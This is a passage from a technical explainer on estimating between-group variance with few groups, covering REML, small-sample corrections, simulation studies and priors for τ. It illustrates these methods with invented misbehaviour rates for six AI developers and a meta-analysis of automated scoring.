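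In a second invented data set, the six measured log-odds are −4.5, −4.3, −4.1, −3.9, −3.7 and −3.5, which correspond to rates from 1.1% to 2.9%, again with standard errors of 0.4. Their standard deviation is 0.37, less than the standard error, so both methods estimate τ as zero. However, the exact 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.83, so τ could plausibly be as large as the 0.76 from the original data set.

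Using the estimate of zero would amount to complete pooling, with all six developers at 1.8% however many tests each had undergone. For an untested developer, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the average:

| Value of τ used | 95% range for an untested developer |
|---|---|
| 0 (the estimate) | 1.3% to 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| 0.83 (the upper limit) | 0.3% to 9.8% |

These ranges allow for error in the estimated average but treat τ as known. The first is the narrowest, and standard software would produce it by default. It is that narrow only because it treats an uncertain estimate of τ as exact.

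A significance test does not solve the problem, because it often misses real differences when there are so few developers. The usual test of whether τ is zero compares Q(0) with the chi-square distribution, and *The heterogeneity statistic I2 can be biased in small meta-analyses* describes it as not very informative with as few studies as most medical meta-analyses have. With six developers and a 5% significance level, the test would detect a τ equal to the standard error only 35% of the time, and a τ half that size 11% of the time. A nonsignificant result therefore does not show that developers are the same. A visible spread in the measurements does not show that they differ either, since Röver and colleagues point out that unequal measurements can be entirely consistent with a τ of zero.

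Kontopantelis, Springate and Reeves (2013) write in *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* that, in their experience, medical researchers are reassured when the estimated variance between studies is zero, and reviewers are less critical. They compared how often zero estimates occurred in simulations and in 57,397 medical meta-analyses, and concluded that many of the meta-analyses, especially small ones, contained real but undetected differences between studies.

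When Kontopantelis and colleagues reanalysed the data with a method that detects more variation, only 1% to 3% of the statistical conclusions changed in cases where the original analysis had found no differences or had allowed for them. This doesn't show that an undetected τ is harmless for predictions, because those conclusions were about the average effect of a treatment, which is less sensitive to τ than a prediction for a new study is. In the second data set above, raising τ from 0 to 0.4 would widen the 95% interval for the average log-odds by about 40% but would nearly triple the width of the range for an untested developer.

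In *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013) propose a penalty, equivalent to a weak prior, that keeps the variance estimate above zero.

### A current case: automated scoring

The same problem affects recent research on AI. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results on how well language models score schoolchildren's short written answers. Each result measured how closely a model's scores agreed with human scores on one of ten exam questions. The 890 results came from only eight studies, which used four broad approaches to training or prompting the models.

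Hardy's most elaborate statistical model let the difficulty of each question vary by study, by language model and by training approach. Each grouping required estimates of ten variances and 45 correlations between questions. Eight studies and four training approaches provide very little information for estimating that many quantities. Hardy therefore refitted the model as a Bayesian model with weak priors, to avoid "overconfidence from boundary estimates" and to stabilise the results with so few groups.

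Some of the intervals became much wider:

| Predictor of agreement with human scorers | Original 95% interval | Bayesian 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Question tests reading comprehension | −0.26 to −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| Agreement between human scorers on the question | −0.07 to 0.04 | −0.27 to 0.28 |
| Language model is GPT-style | −0.31 to 0.04 | −0.58 to −0.14 |
| Size of the language model's vocabulary | −0.04 to 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

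The interval for reading comprehension became nearly seven times as wide, and the one for human agreement became five times as wide. Both predictors describe the questions, and there were only ten questions. The wider interval for reading comprehension is also close to the intervals from five simpler models that Hardy fitted, so the unstable fit probably produced the very narrow one.

Refitting did not change the interval for vocabulary size, but it moved the interval for GPT-style models far enough to exclude zero. A Bayesian refit therefore does not always make conclusions more cautious. Hardy does not report how much of the change came from removing boundary estimates and how much from the priors, and advises readers to rely only on the direction of the effects.

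## What simulation studies found with few groups

The intervals for τ calculated so far assume normal distributions and known standard errors. Statisticians check such methods by choosing true values, generating hundreds or thousands of artificial data sets from them, fitting the model to each one and comparing the estimates with the true values. Two common measures are bias, the average error of the estimates, and coverage, the share of data sets whose 95% interval contains the true value. Coverage well below 95% usually means the intervals are too narrow.

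Some statisticians consider five groups enough, and others want thirty or more. Much of the disagreement comes from what their studies tried to estimate, which could be the average μ, the spread τ, or the true value for a group outside the data. Political scientists and medical researchers usually care most about an average or a treatment effect, so a finding that a method "works with five groups" is often no evidence of how well it estimates τ or the value for a new group.

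### Estimating the average

Having few groups adds little bias to an estimated average. *Evaluating tests for cluster-randomized trials with few clusters* (2022) covers trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment. The bias in the estimated treatment effect was below 0.01 in most of its scenarios. In a simulation with ten clusters, *Handling incomplete outcomes and covariates in cluster-randomized trials* (2024) reports negligible bias for its recommended estimators and coverage only one to three percentage points too low.

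The average can also be insensitive to mistakes about τ. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (Brehm, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 priors for the spread between groups. In one model, of 10 or 30 people each measured at four ages, all 14 priors gave nearly the same estimate of the overall slope with age, with good coverage. Yet when the true τ was 0.1, one prior never produced an interval for τ that contained that value. Each person's own measurements provide evidence about the slope, so it depends less on τ than an average across developers does.

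The best-known dispute about averages is over whether political scientists can use multilevel models with only a few countries. In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, Stegmueller (2013) simulated as few as five countries, with 500 people in each. The results appeared to show that maximum likelihood gave biased estimates of country-level effects when there were fewer than 20 countries. The intervals were also much too narrow, and Stegmueller recommended Bayesian methods instead.

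The simulations showed a bias in the estimated effect because they used too few artificial data sets and restarted from the same random seed in each condition, so the same chance errors recurred and looked like a pattern. In a linear model with normal errors, the estimate is unbiased however few countries there are. Reversing the sign of every random error leaves the estimated variances unchanged and reverses the error in the estimated effect, so positive and negative errors cancel on average.

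The intervals were indeed too narrow, but an analyst can fix both causes. Maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between countries, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 comes from a normal distribution, which ignores the uncertainty in that variance. With six groups and no measurement error, a nominal 95% interval for the average contains the true value 87% of the time using maximum likelihood and 89% using REML. Using REML with a t distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, raises this to 95%.

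A simple rule for testing the effect of a group-level characteristic sets the degrees of freedom at J − l − 1, where J is the number of groups and l is the number of such characteristics in the model. With six developers, a test of whether those with a published safety policy have lower rates would have four degrees of freedom, so a 95% interval would extend 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate. With REML and this rule, intervals are accurate in Stegmueller's own set-up for as few as five countries. But his artificial data were well behaved, and data from real countries or developers may not be.

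### Corrections for the average

Several standard corrections serve the same purpose in more complicated data. The usual standard error of an average is calculated as if the estimated τ were exact. The Kenward–Roger adjustment enlarges this standard error to allow for error in the estimated variances, then adjusts the degrees of freedom of a t distribution accordingly.

The Hartung–Knapp adjustment, common in medical meta-analysis, calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the results:

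SE² = Σ v_j (y_j − μ̂)² / ((J − 1) Σ v_j), with v_j = 1/(τ̂² + s_j²).

It then uses a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. When all developers have the same standard error, the standard error of the estimated mean reduces to S_y/√J, and the 95% interval has exact coverage if the two-level model holds.

For the six invented developers, the usual interval for the average rate is 0.9% to 3.5%, and the Hartung–Knapp interval is 0.7% to 4.3%. The Hartung–Knapp adjustment corrects how uncertainty about the average is calculated but adds no information about the spread between developers, so the 95% interval for τ stays at 0.36 to 2.07.

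The Hartung–Knapp adjustment can also shrink the standard error when results happen to lie close together. In the second invented data set, where the estimate of τ was zero, it reduces the standard error from the conventional 0.163 to 0.153. Cautious analysts use the larger of the two.

The wild cluster bootstrap tests a proposed value of the average without relying on a t distribution. The analyst calculates how far each group lies from the proposed value, flips the sign of each group's difference at random to create new data sets, and counts how often the test statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. Five groups allow only 32 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern gives an equally extreme result. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/16, or 6.25%, so the test cannot reject the proposed value at the 5% level. With six groups the minimum is 3.1%. Other random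 multipliers avoid this limit, but none improves the estimate of τ.

Corrections also matter for rare outcomes. *Leveraging baseline covariates to analyze small cluster-randomized trials* (2022) simulated trials with a rare yes-or-no outcome, which is similar to testing for rare misbehaviour. The intervals were for the treatment effect, not the variance between clusters, and used "sandwich" standard errors, which are calculated from the observed scatter between clusters. In the simpler models, most versions of these standard errors gave intervals with low coverage when there were fewer than 30 clusters, and the uncorrected version could still do so at 30. A small-sample correction brought coverage closest to 95%. In models that reweighted the data, this correction was generally accurate, though coverage fell slightly short in some cases with six clusters.

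### Estimating the spread

Estimating τ is much harder, and correct coverage doesn't guarantee a useful interval. In one simulation, Chang and colleagues generated 100 data sets with ten clusters of ten observations. The true variance was 1, and the maximum likelihood estimates had almost no bias, averaging 0.99. But their standard deviation was 0.56, so a typical estimate was wrong by around half the true value. This was an easy case for maximum likelihood, because the random effects were known to have a mean of zero.

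Another simulation compared the usual normal interval for a variance with the paper's chi-square interval, using 1,000 data sets per setting. Each range below includes results for two variances, whose true values were 0.5 and 1.5.

| Clusters | Observations per cluster | Coverage, normal interval | Coverage, chi-square interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 65% | 76–81% |
| 2 | 100 | 72–73% | 93–94% |
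| 5 | 10 | 74–78% | 87–90% |
| 5 | 100 | 81% | 93–94% |
| 10 | 10 | 82–84% | 89–90% |
| 10 | 100 | 85–87% | 94–96% |

With more observations, the chi-square interval's coverage came close to 95%, even with two clusters. The normal interval's coverage with five clusters stayed near 81%, close to the 82% that theory predicts for perfect measurements. However, the chi-square interval for two clusters is too wide to help a forecaster much, since its upper limit for the standard deviation is 12 times the lower one.

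Methods can disagree about the variance between groups even when the number of groups is fairly large. Browne and Draper (2006), in *A comparison of Bayesian and likelihood-based methods for fitting multilevel models*, analysed the mathematics scores of 887 pupils in 48 London schools. Every method gave an average score of 30.6, but the estimated variance between schools was 5.16 with maximum likelihood, 5.32 with REML and 6.09 with a Bayesian model. The REML interval ran from 2.22 to 8.43 and the Bayesian interval from 3.18 to 10.6.

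In their simulations of such models, both approaches could produce roughly unbiased estimates of the variance. But both had trouble reaching 95% coverage in small samples when little of the total variation lay between groups. So even with only six developers, the analysis is easier if they differ greatly and each is measured precisely.

#### Yes-or-no outcomes

Misbehaviour counts need a binomial model, and software often fits such models with approximations that can distort the estimated variance. Browne and Draper illustrate this using simulated data with the same structure as a Guatemalan health survey, which covered 2,449 births to 1,558 women in 161 communities. The true variance between women was 1. A quick approximation gave an estimate of zero, a better one gave 0.49, and a Bayesian model gave 0.92. The approximations were inaccurate because there were fewer than two births per woman,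 even though there were many women. A similar problem could arise if each developer has very few bad cases.

Grilli and Innocenti (2016), in *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects*, simulated yes-or-no outcomes for ten groups of one kind combined with ten of another. A similar design would have ten developers' models all attempt the same ten scenarios. When the true standard deviation was 0.1 on the log-odds scale, maximum likelihood estimated the variance as exactly zero in more than 20% of data sets, even with large samples. When the standard deviation was 0.5, zero estimates were a serious problem only when each pair of groups had a single observation.

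Estimating τ as zero would do little harm to a risk forecast if the true value is 0.1. With an average rate of 1.8%, 95% of developers would then have rates between 1.5% and 2.2%, so treating them as identical is nearly right.

The Bayesian method in the same study generally overestimated the variances, sometimes giving values above 2. Grilli and Innocenti discarded the data sets that produced those values before calculating the method's bias, arguing that an analyst would reject such results and change the prior. That is a reasonable description of practice, but excluding the data sets makes the method look more reliable than it would be for an analyst who accepted the first result.

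#### What priors do in simulations

A prior can stabilise an estimate of τ, but with eight groups it can also determine that estimate. Brehm and colleagues tested this using a standard teaching example in which eight schools measured the effect of coaching on exam scores. They kept the original standard errors of 9 to 18 points and generated 100 data sets for each of three true values of τ. They fixed the mean at zero so the model didn't have to estimate it.

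The table shows the average estimate of τ under four priors. Statisticians have long used the inverse-gamma distribution as a prior for variances because it makes the calculations easy.

| Prior | True τ = 0.4 | True τ = 2 | True τ = 10 | Coverage at τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom, scale 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5% |
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) on τ² | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 20% |
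| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on τ² | 2.5 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 88% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1.2 times the true τ | 1.1 | 3.1 | 8.6 | 100% |

With the half-t prior, the estimate barely changed when the true spread increased 25-fold. The half-Cauchy prior did much better, but its scale depended on the true τ, which a real analyst would not know. Its intervals had 100% coverage, but they were wide, averaging 20.7 points at τ = 10.

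Despite these results, a half-t prior with scale 1 may still be sensible for developers, because its suitability depends on the units of the data. One point is tiny compared with the standard errors of the school data, whereas one unit of log-odds is well within the plausible range for τ in the invented data.

Tighter priors gave shorter intervals. When τ was 10, an inverse-gamma prior centred on the true τ, with ten degrees of freedom, cut the average interval length to 9.0 points. Brehm and colleagues interpret a prior's degrees of freedom as the number of groups that would provide the same amount of information, so this prior contributed more information than the eight schools did. An analyst who used it for six developers would be relying mostly on outside information.

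Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, also centred strong priors on the true variance, and calls this a best case. The simulations used 10, 30 or 100 clusters, with 200 data sets per condition. Liu concludes that the strong priors gave more accurate variance estimates than weak ones, but elsewhere describes the bias under the two as nearly identical. One explanation Liu offers is that the supposedly weak prior is informative when the true variance is close to 1. The study is therefore better evidence that accurate prior knowledge helps than that an analyst with ten groups can get that knowledge from the data.

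Earlier simulations that Liu summarises seem to disagree about weak inverse-gamma priors. McNeish and Stapleton found that these priors biased the variance downward with 8 to 14 clusters. Bolin and colleagues found that they gave less bias than maximum likelihood for yes-or-no outcomes with 10 and 20 clusters. These findings can both be right, because maximum likelihood is a poor standard of comparison, and an estimate can be less biased than maximum likelihood and still be too low. The direction of the error also depends on the true spread. In the table, the inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior overestimated τ when it was 0.4 or 2 and underestimated it when it was 10.

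### Predicting a new group

A good interval for the average does not guarantee a good prediction for an untested developer. The usual 95% range for a new group is

μ̂ ± c √(τ̂² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the average, and c is 1.96 for a normal distribution or 2.57 for a t distribution with five degrees of freedom. For the six invented developers, τ̂² is 0.58 and SE² is 0.12. Most of the width comes from τ̂², so improving the standard error of the average does little for the prediction.

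The table gives the coverage of this range under the two-level model for six developers, each with a standard error of 0.4, with τ estimated by REML.

| True τ | Coverage with the normal distribution | Coverage with the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87% | 94% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 88% |
| 0.76 | 85% | 91% |
| Much larger than 0.4 | 89% | 95% |

Coverage is worst when τ is similar to the measurement error. At τ = 0.4, REML estimates τ as zero in 22% of data sets, and in those cases the normal range contains the new developer's true rate only 51% of the time. At τ = 0.2, zero estimates are more common but less harmful, because the developers are in fact similar.

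The t distribution helps by widening the range, but it doesn't fully solve the problem when measurement error is large. For the original invented data, it changes the range for a seventh developer from 0.4%–8.6% to 0.2%–13.6%. Both ranges use the same estimate of τ, but only the wider one includes values above 10%.

The next table summarises which methods help with which estimate.

| Method | Average | Spread τ | Untested developer |
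|---|---|---|---|
| REML instead of maximum likelihood | Wider, more accurate interval | Less downward bias | Wider range, often still too narrow |
| Kenward–Roger or Hartung–Knapp | Coverage closer to 95% | No improvement | Very little improvement |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Better tests, if there are enough groups | No improvement | No improvement |
| Chi-square or Q-profile interval | No improvement | Better coverage, but a wide interval | Shows which values of τ to try |
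| t distribution for the prediction | No improvement | No improvement | Better coverage |
| Prior for τ | Often little change | Depends on the prior | Depends on the prior |

### Are five or thirty groups enough?

Textbooks and guides in fields such as ecology often give five groups as the minimum for a random effect. That minimum is defensible for some purposes, since with five groups a t-based interval for the average can work and, as noted earlier, partial pooling can reduce expected error.

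But five groups are far too few to determine τ, as the chi-square intervals showed. The "at least five" rule therefore doesn't justify using a single estimate of τ as if it were the true value.

Liu attributes the recommendation of about thirty groups to simulations and empirical work, including Browne and Draper's, in which maximum likelihood estimates of variances were unreliable with fewer groups. Thirty also appears in the trials with rare outcomes described above, but there it concerns interval coverage for a treatment effect whose standard errors are mostly too small.

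The usual normal interval for a variance stops being badly wrong at roughly thirty groups. With perfect measurements and a known mean, it covers the true variance 82% of the time with five groups, 92% with thirty and 93% with fifty. A chi-square interval gets the coverage right with fewer than thirty groups. But even thirty groups don't give a precise estimate of τ. In the earlier example with thirty developers, the 95% interval for τ ran from 0.55 to 1.08.

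Neither rule considers how large τ is compared with the measurement error. Grilli and Innocenti found that all their methods performed satisfactorily when the variances were 1 but had trouble when they were very small. A rule that counted only groups would not distinguish these cases. Frontier AI has too few developers to satisfy the rule of thirty anyway, so it is more useful to ask how much uncertainty remains with the developers that exist.

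### Should an analyst use fixed effects instead?

Analysts with few groups often avoid τ by using a fixed-effects model. They give each developer its own parameter and don't assume that the developers come from a common distribution. This is the "no pooling" approach described earlier.

There are good reasons to use fixed effects. They do not require the analyst to believe that companies as different as OpenAI and DeepSeek are exchangeable, and a bad estimate of τ can't distort the results. They also suit comparisons within each developer. If evaluators tested every developer's model with and without a monitoring system, fixed effects would remove the permanent differences between developers and isolate the monitor's effect. This works best if the monitor has a similar effect at every developer. If the effect varies, predicting the monitor's benefit at a new developer requires an estimate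 of that variation, which is again hard to get from so few developers.

Fixed effects have drawbacks even for existing developers. Without partial pooling, the estimate for a developer with only two or three bad cases stays very noisy. The model also cannot separate the effect of a fixed characteristic, such as having a published safety policy, from other differences between developers, because the six developer parameters already account for all of those differences.

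The decisive objection to using the model for forecasting is that it has no parameter for a seventh developer. The analyst can't predict that developer's rate from the six estimates without assuming how it relates to them, for example by using their average as the prediction. In the invented data, the 95% interval for the average of the six developers' log-odds corresponds to rates from 1.3% to 2.5%. That interval is sensible for the six companies, but if τ is 0.76, an interval calculated this way would contain a seventh developer's true rate only about 30% of the time.

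An analyst could instead widen the range using the spread of the six fixed effects, but this again means assuming a common distribution and estimating τ. Fixed effects are a reasonable choice for comparing Developer A with Developer F, and the same analyst can fit a random-effects model to predict a new entrant. That prediction requires a defensible range of values for τ, which data from six developers alone cannot provide.

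## Prior distributions for the between-developer standard deviation

The prior on the between-developer standard deviation, τ, matters most for values that the data cannot rule out. With few developers, those values include some close to zero and some far above the observed spread, so analysts compare priors mainly by their shape in these two regions.

The marginal likelihood measures how well each value of τ fits the data after averaging over the unknown μ. With a flat prior on μ and equal standard errors, it is

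L(τ) ∝ (τ² + s²)^(−(J−1)/2) × exp(−(J−1)S_y² / (2(τ² + s²))).

Multiplying this function by the prior density gives the shape of the posterior for τ. The likelihood is above zero at τ = 0, so no set of measurements can completely rule out that all developers are the same. When τ is very large, the exponential term is close to 1 and the likelihood falls in proportion to 1/τ^(J−1). Doubling τ then divides the likelihood by 32 with six developers and by 4 with three.

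### Inverse-gamma priors and the eight schools

The inverse-gamma prior mentioned earlier has this density for the variance:

p(τ²) ∝ (τ²)^(−α−1) exp(−β/τ²).

If τ² has an inverse-gamma prior with parameters α and β, its updated distribution given the other quantities in the model is also inverse-gamma, so a simulation program can draw from it directly. The prior is equivalent to 2α degrees of freedom of data, so a tiny α appears to add almost no information. The examples supplied with Bugs, a program for Bayesian modelling, set both α and β to 0.001.

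*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that this appearance is misleading, using the eight-schools coaching data on which Brehm and colleagues based their simulations. The students were coached for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which was scored from 200 to 800 points. Gelman considered 100 points a realistic upper limit for τ, which here is the standard deviation of the true coaching effects across schools.

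He fitted the same model with three priors. A uniform prior on τ gave a posterior mostly below 20 points, with a slight tail above that. An inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior on τ² gave much lower values and pulled the schools' estimates closer together. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior had an even sharper peak near zero and distorted the posterior further.

The inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior puts 94% of its probability on values of τ between 0.5 and 5 points. The likelihood barely changes over that range, so the posterior is almost the same as the prior.

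The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior puts about 97% of its probability on values of τ above one million points, which the data rule out. Over the remaining values, its density peaks at 0.045 points and then falls roughly as 1/τ, so it is about 90 times as high at 0.1 points as at 10 points. Smaller parameters make this worse by adding more weight near zero. Dividing both by 100, for example, moves the peak to 0.0045 points. As both parameters approach zero, the posterior stops being a probability distribution, because the area under 1/τ near zero is infinite and the likelihood does not vanish there.

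*On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) criticises inverse-gamma priors for the opposite error. The prior density is zero at τ = 0 but the likelihood is not, so the posterior is biased away from zero. Both criticisms are correct, because the exponential term pushes probability away from zero and toward a peak, which may be too low or too high depending on β and the units of the data. This is consistent with the simulations by Brehm and colleagues, in which the same inverse-gamma prior overestimated small values of τ and underestimated a large one.

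On the log-odds scale, the inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior gives τ only a 0.2% probability of being below 0.4. It would therefore make developers look too different, even though it made the schools in the eight schools example look too similar.

Röver and colleagues explain that this family seemed natural because it is convenient for the simpler problem of estimating the variance of a normal distribution from observed values when the mean is known. In that problem, two unequal values prove that the variance is above zero, but unequal measurements in the two-level model don't prove that the between-developer variance is.

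### Uniform priors and the three schools

A uniform prior gives every value of τ the same density. It is "improper", meaning the total area under it is infinite, but the posterior can still be proper if the likelihood falls fast enough as τ increases.

With a uniform prior on τ and J groups, the upper tail of the posterior falls as 1/τ^(J−1). The area under this tail must be finite, which requires at least three groups. A uniform prior on the variance τ² is equivalent to a density on τ proportional to τ, which raises the minimum to four groups. A uniform prior on log τ does not work with any number of groups, because it is equivalent to a density on τ proportional to 1/τ, which gives the posterior an infinite area near zero.

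For rare misbehaviour, the number of developers that count toward this minimum can be smaller than J. If evaluators found no bad cases at a developer, its results set no lower limit on its log-odds, so they don't help rule out a very large τ. In a binomial model with flat priors on μ and τ, at least three developers must each have both bad and good cases. A data set of six developers in which four had no bad cases would not meet this requirement. Gelman adds that the minimum can rise when the model includes predictors, such as whether a developer has a published safety policy.

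Meeting the minimum is not enough for a sensible answer. Gelman repeated his analysis using only the first three of the eight schools. Under the uniform prior, the posterior for τ had an extremely long upper tail, with values too high to be reasonable for a coaching programme. He then tried a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, whose density is proportional to

1 / (1 + (τ/25)²).

He chose 25 because it was a bit higher than he expected τ to be. The new prior removed much of the unrealistic tail and left the lower part of the posterior almost unchanged.

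The half-Cauchy density falls as 1/τ² when τ is large, so the tail of the posterior falls as 1/τ^(J+1). The table shows the posterior probability that τ exceeds twice some large value, given that it exceeds that value.

| Groups | Uniform prior | Half-Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| 6 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| 8 | 1/64 | 1/256 |

A half-Cauchy prior has the same effect far out in the tail as two extra groups. The uniform prior looked harmless with eight schools because the likelihood already controlled the tail. With five developers, the uniform prior does exactly as well in the tail as the half-Cauchy did with three schools, a result that satisfied Gelman.

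A uniform prior with no upper limit also makes estimates of τ too high on average. Suppose the true τ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some limit. If the analyst uses that same distribution as the prior, the posterior means will be right on average. Removing the limit from the prior raises every posterior mean without changing the true values, so the estimates become too high. Gelman regards this as unavoidable when a quantity cannot be negative.

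He recommended starting with a uniform prior on τ unless there are fewer than about five groups. With fewer, or when the analyst wants to rule out very large values of τ, he recommended a prior from the half-t family. Five to eight developers fall just above his threshold, but he also worried about overestimates with "4 or 5" groups. He was also thinking mainly of estimates for the groups in the data. The case for a half-t prior is stronger when forecasting for an untested developer, because the forecast is more sensitive to large values of τ.

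For programs that require a proper prior, Gelman suggests a uniform distribution over a wide range, such as 0 to 100 points in the schools example. Röver and colleagues point out that the sudden cutoff may be hard to justify. An analyst who sets the limit at 100 treats 99 as plausible and 101 as impossible.

### Half-Cauchy, half-t and half-normal priors

The half-t density is

p(τ) ∝ (1 + (1/ν)(τ/A)²)^(−(ν+1)/2),

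where A is the scale and ν is the number of degrees of freedom. The scale sets the general size of τ, and ν sets the thickness of the tail. With ν = 1 it is the half-Cauchy, and as ν increases it approaches the half-normal, whose density is proportional to exp(−τ²/(2A²)). Making A extremely large turns any of them into a uniform prior.

These densities are all flat at τ = 0 and nearly constant for small values of τ, so they neither force τ away from zero nor pull it strongly toward zero. They differ in the upper tail, which falls as 1/τ² for the half-Cauchy, as 1/τ⁵ for a half-t with four degrees of freedom, and faster than any power of τ for the half-normal.

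Gelman also removed the computational reason for preferring the inverse-gamma. He wrote each group's deviation from the average as the product of a shared multiplier and a group-specific term. A normal prior centred at zero on the multiplier and an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of the group-specific terms together give τ a half-t prior, and the program can still draw each part from a standard distribution.

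#### Polson and Scott's case for the half-Cauchy

Polson and Scott argue for the half-Cauchy differently, by calculating how accurate its estimates are over repeated samples. They consider a set of group means, each measured once with the same error variance, and add up the squared errors of the estimates. They compare this total with that of the James–Stein estimator, which pulls all the measurements toward a common point and, with three or more groups, has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements.

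In their calculations for 7 and 15 groups, estimates based on a half-Cauchy prior had about the same error as James–Stein overall, and less when the true means were close to the common point. They also examined a wider family of priors that includes the half-Cauchy. Some of these priors did much better when the true means were close together, but were worse than the raw measurements for other true values. The half-Cauchy was a compromise between these gains and losses.

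They concede that there is "no iron-clad reason" to choose the half-Cauchy over other members of the family, and that outside knowledge could favour another prior. Their result concerns estimates for groups in the data, so it is relevant to partial pooling for Developers A to F but only weakly supports using the half-Cauchy to forecast a seventh developer. A prior could give excellent estimates for the six and still put far too much probability on extreme values of τ, because the estimates for well-measured developers hardly change once τ is much larger than the standard error.

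Another problem with Polson and Scott's prior is that its scale depends on the number of tests. They express τ as a multiple of the measurement error and give that multiple a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. For the invented measurements, with standard errors of 0.4, the prior on τ would have scale 0.4. If evaluators ran four times as many tests, the scale would drop to 0.2, although the developers had not changed. Polson and Scott note that they have not settled how to set the scale when some groups have more data than others, as is normal in AI evaluations.

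#### Gelman's later preference

Gelman has since moved to a prior with a thinner tail. In a 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had stopped using uniform and inverse-gamma priors, had used half-Cauchy and half-t priors among others, and "now we're favoring unit half-normal", which is a half-normal with a scale of 1.

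He doesn't explain the change there because the post is about making simulations run faster. Röver and colleagues cite his online recommendations from the same year for the view that the uniform prior's upper tail is heavy enough to be "anti-conservative". Similar reasoning would also count against the half-Cauchy. A unit half-normal only makes sense if the analyst has scaled the data so that a τ of 2 or more is very unlikely, and it would be far too narrow for the schools example.

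### Exponential and gamma priors

The exponential prior has density p(τ) = λ exp(−λτ). The density is highest at zero and falls immediately, so even among small values of τ, smaller ones get more weight. If the prior mean is 1, the density at τ = 0.4 is 67% of the density at zero, compared with 92% for a half-normal prior with scale 1. The exponential's upper tail is heavier than the half-normal's and lighter than the half-Cauchy's.

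Röver and colleagues give two justifications for the exponential prior. First, it has the greatest entropy of all distributions on positive values with a given mean, which roughly means that it assumes the least beyond that mean. Second, it is the penalised-complexity prior for this problem. Such priors treat τ = 0, where all groups are identical, as the simpler model and penalise departures from it. With an exponential prior, each additional unit of τ lowers the log density by the same amount.

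A preference for simplicity is reasonable when the model may not need a variance component. It is harder to defend for developers, since few people would expect companies with different training data and safety staff to have exactly the same rate of misbehaviour. The preference has a modest practical effect, though, and an analyst who expects small differences between developers may still find the exponential prior suitable.

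Chung and colleagues' penalty against zero estimates of τ corresponds to a gamma prior and is meant for analysts who want a single best estimate instead of a full posterior. According to figures Röver cites, 57% of the estimates of τ in a large collection of Cochrane meta-analyses were exactly zero.

With a shape parameter of 2, the gamma density is proportional to τ exp(−λτ). It is zero at τ = 0 and rises linearly near zero, so the posterior mode is always above zero. The estimate can still be arbitrarily close to zero if the data strongly favour a small τ. An inverse-gamma prior is much more restrictive, because its density stays practically at zero for some distance before rising.

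In the second invented data set, with rates from 1.1% to 2.9%, REML estimated τ as zero. Adding the logarithm of τ to the restricted log-likelihood, which corresponds to a gamma prior with shape 2 and a λ close to zero, gives an estimate of 0.33. This is more believable than zero, though the exact interval runs up to 0.83. The penalty also raises nonzero estimates; in the original data, the estimate rises from 0.76 to 0.90.

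Gelman's post also describes a prior that avoids zero as useful for a point estimate but unnecessary for an analyst who averages over the whole posterior, because values of τ near zero are then only one part of the average.

### What a prior's scale means

Röver and colleagues compare several priors, each scaled so that τ has a median of 1. The last two columns of the table cover the central 95% of group effects (how far a group's true value lies from the average), allowing for uncertainty in τ.

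| Prior | Scale | 95% quantile of τ | Group effects | As odds ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal | 1.48 | 2.91 | ±3.24 | 0.039 to 25.5 |
| Half-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.35 | 3.75 | ±3.85 | 0.021 to 46.8 |
| Exponential | 1.44 | 4.32 | ±4.33 | 0.013 to 75.9 |
| Half-Cauchy | 1.00 | 12.7 | ±10.10 | 0.00004 to 24,371 |

Under the half-normal prior, 95% of developers have odds of misbehaving within a factor of about 25 of the average developer's. Under the half-Cauchy, the factor is more than 24,000. If the average developer's rate is 1.8%, the range is 0.07% to 32% under the half-normal, and less than one in a million to 99.8% under the half-Cauchy. An analyst who chooses the half-Cauchy because it seems neutral therefore assumes, before seeing any data, that a developer could easily misbehave almost always or almost never.

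A median of 1 is only a common reference point and is high for log-odds. Röver and colleagues also give results for half-normal priors with different scales. The last column below shows their ranges applied to an average rate of 1.8%.

| Half-normal scale | Median τ | 95% quantile of τ | Odds ratios, 95% range | Developers' rates, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.65 to 1.55 | 1.2% to 2.8% |
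| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.34 to 2.98 | 0.6% to 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 0.11 to 8.89 | 0.2% to 14% |
| 2.0 | 1.35 | 3.92 | 0.013 to 79.0 | 0.02% to 59% |

These scales can be interpreted only if the report states the units of the outcome, because τ has the same units. Gelman's half-Cauchy prior with scale 25 was sensible for outcomes measured in test points. On the log-odds scale, the same prior would have a median τ of 25, and at that value a developer one standard deviation above the average would have odds about 70 billion times those of an average developer. The base of the logarithm also matters. One unit of natural log-odds multiplies the odds by 2.7 and one unit of base-10 log-odds multiplies them by 10, so a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1 is more than twice as wide in base 10.

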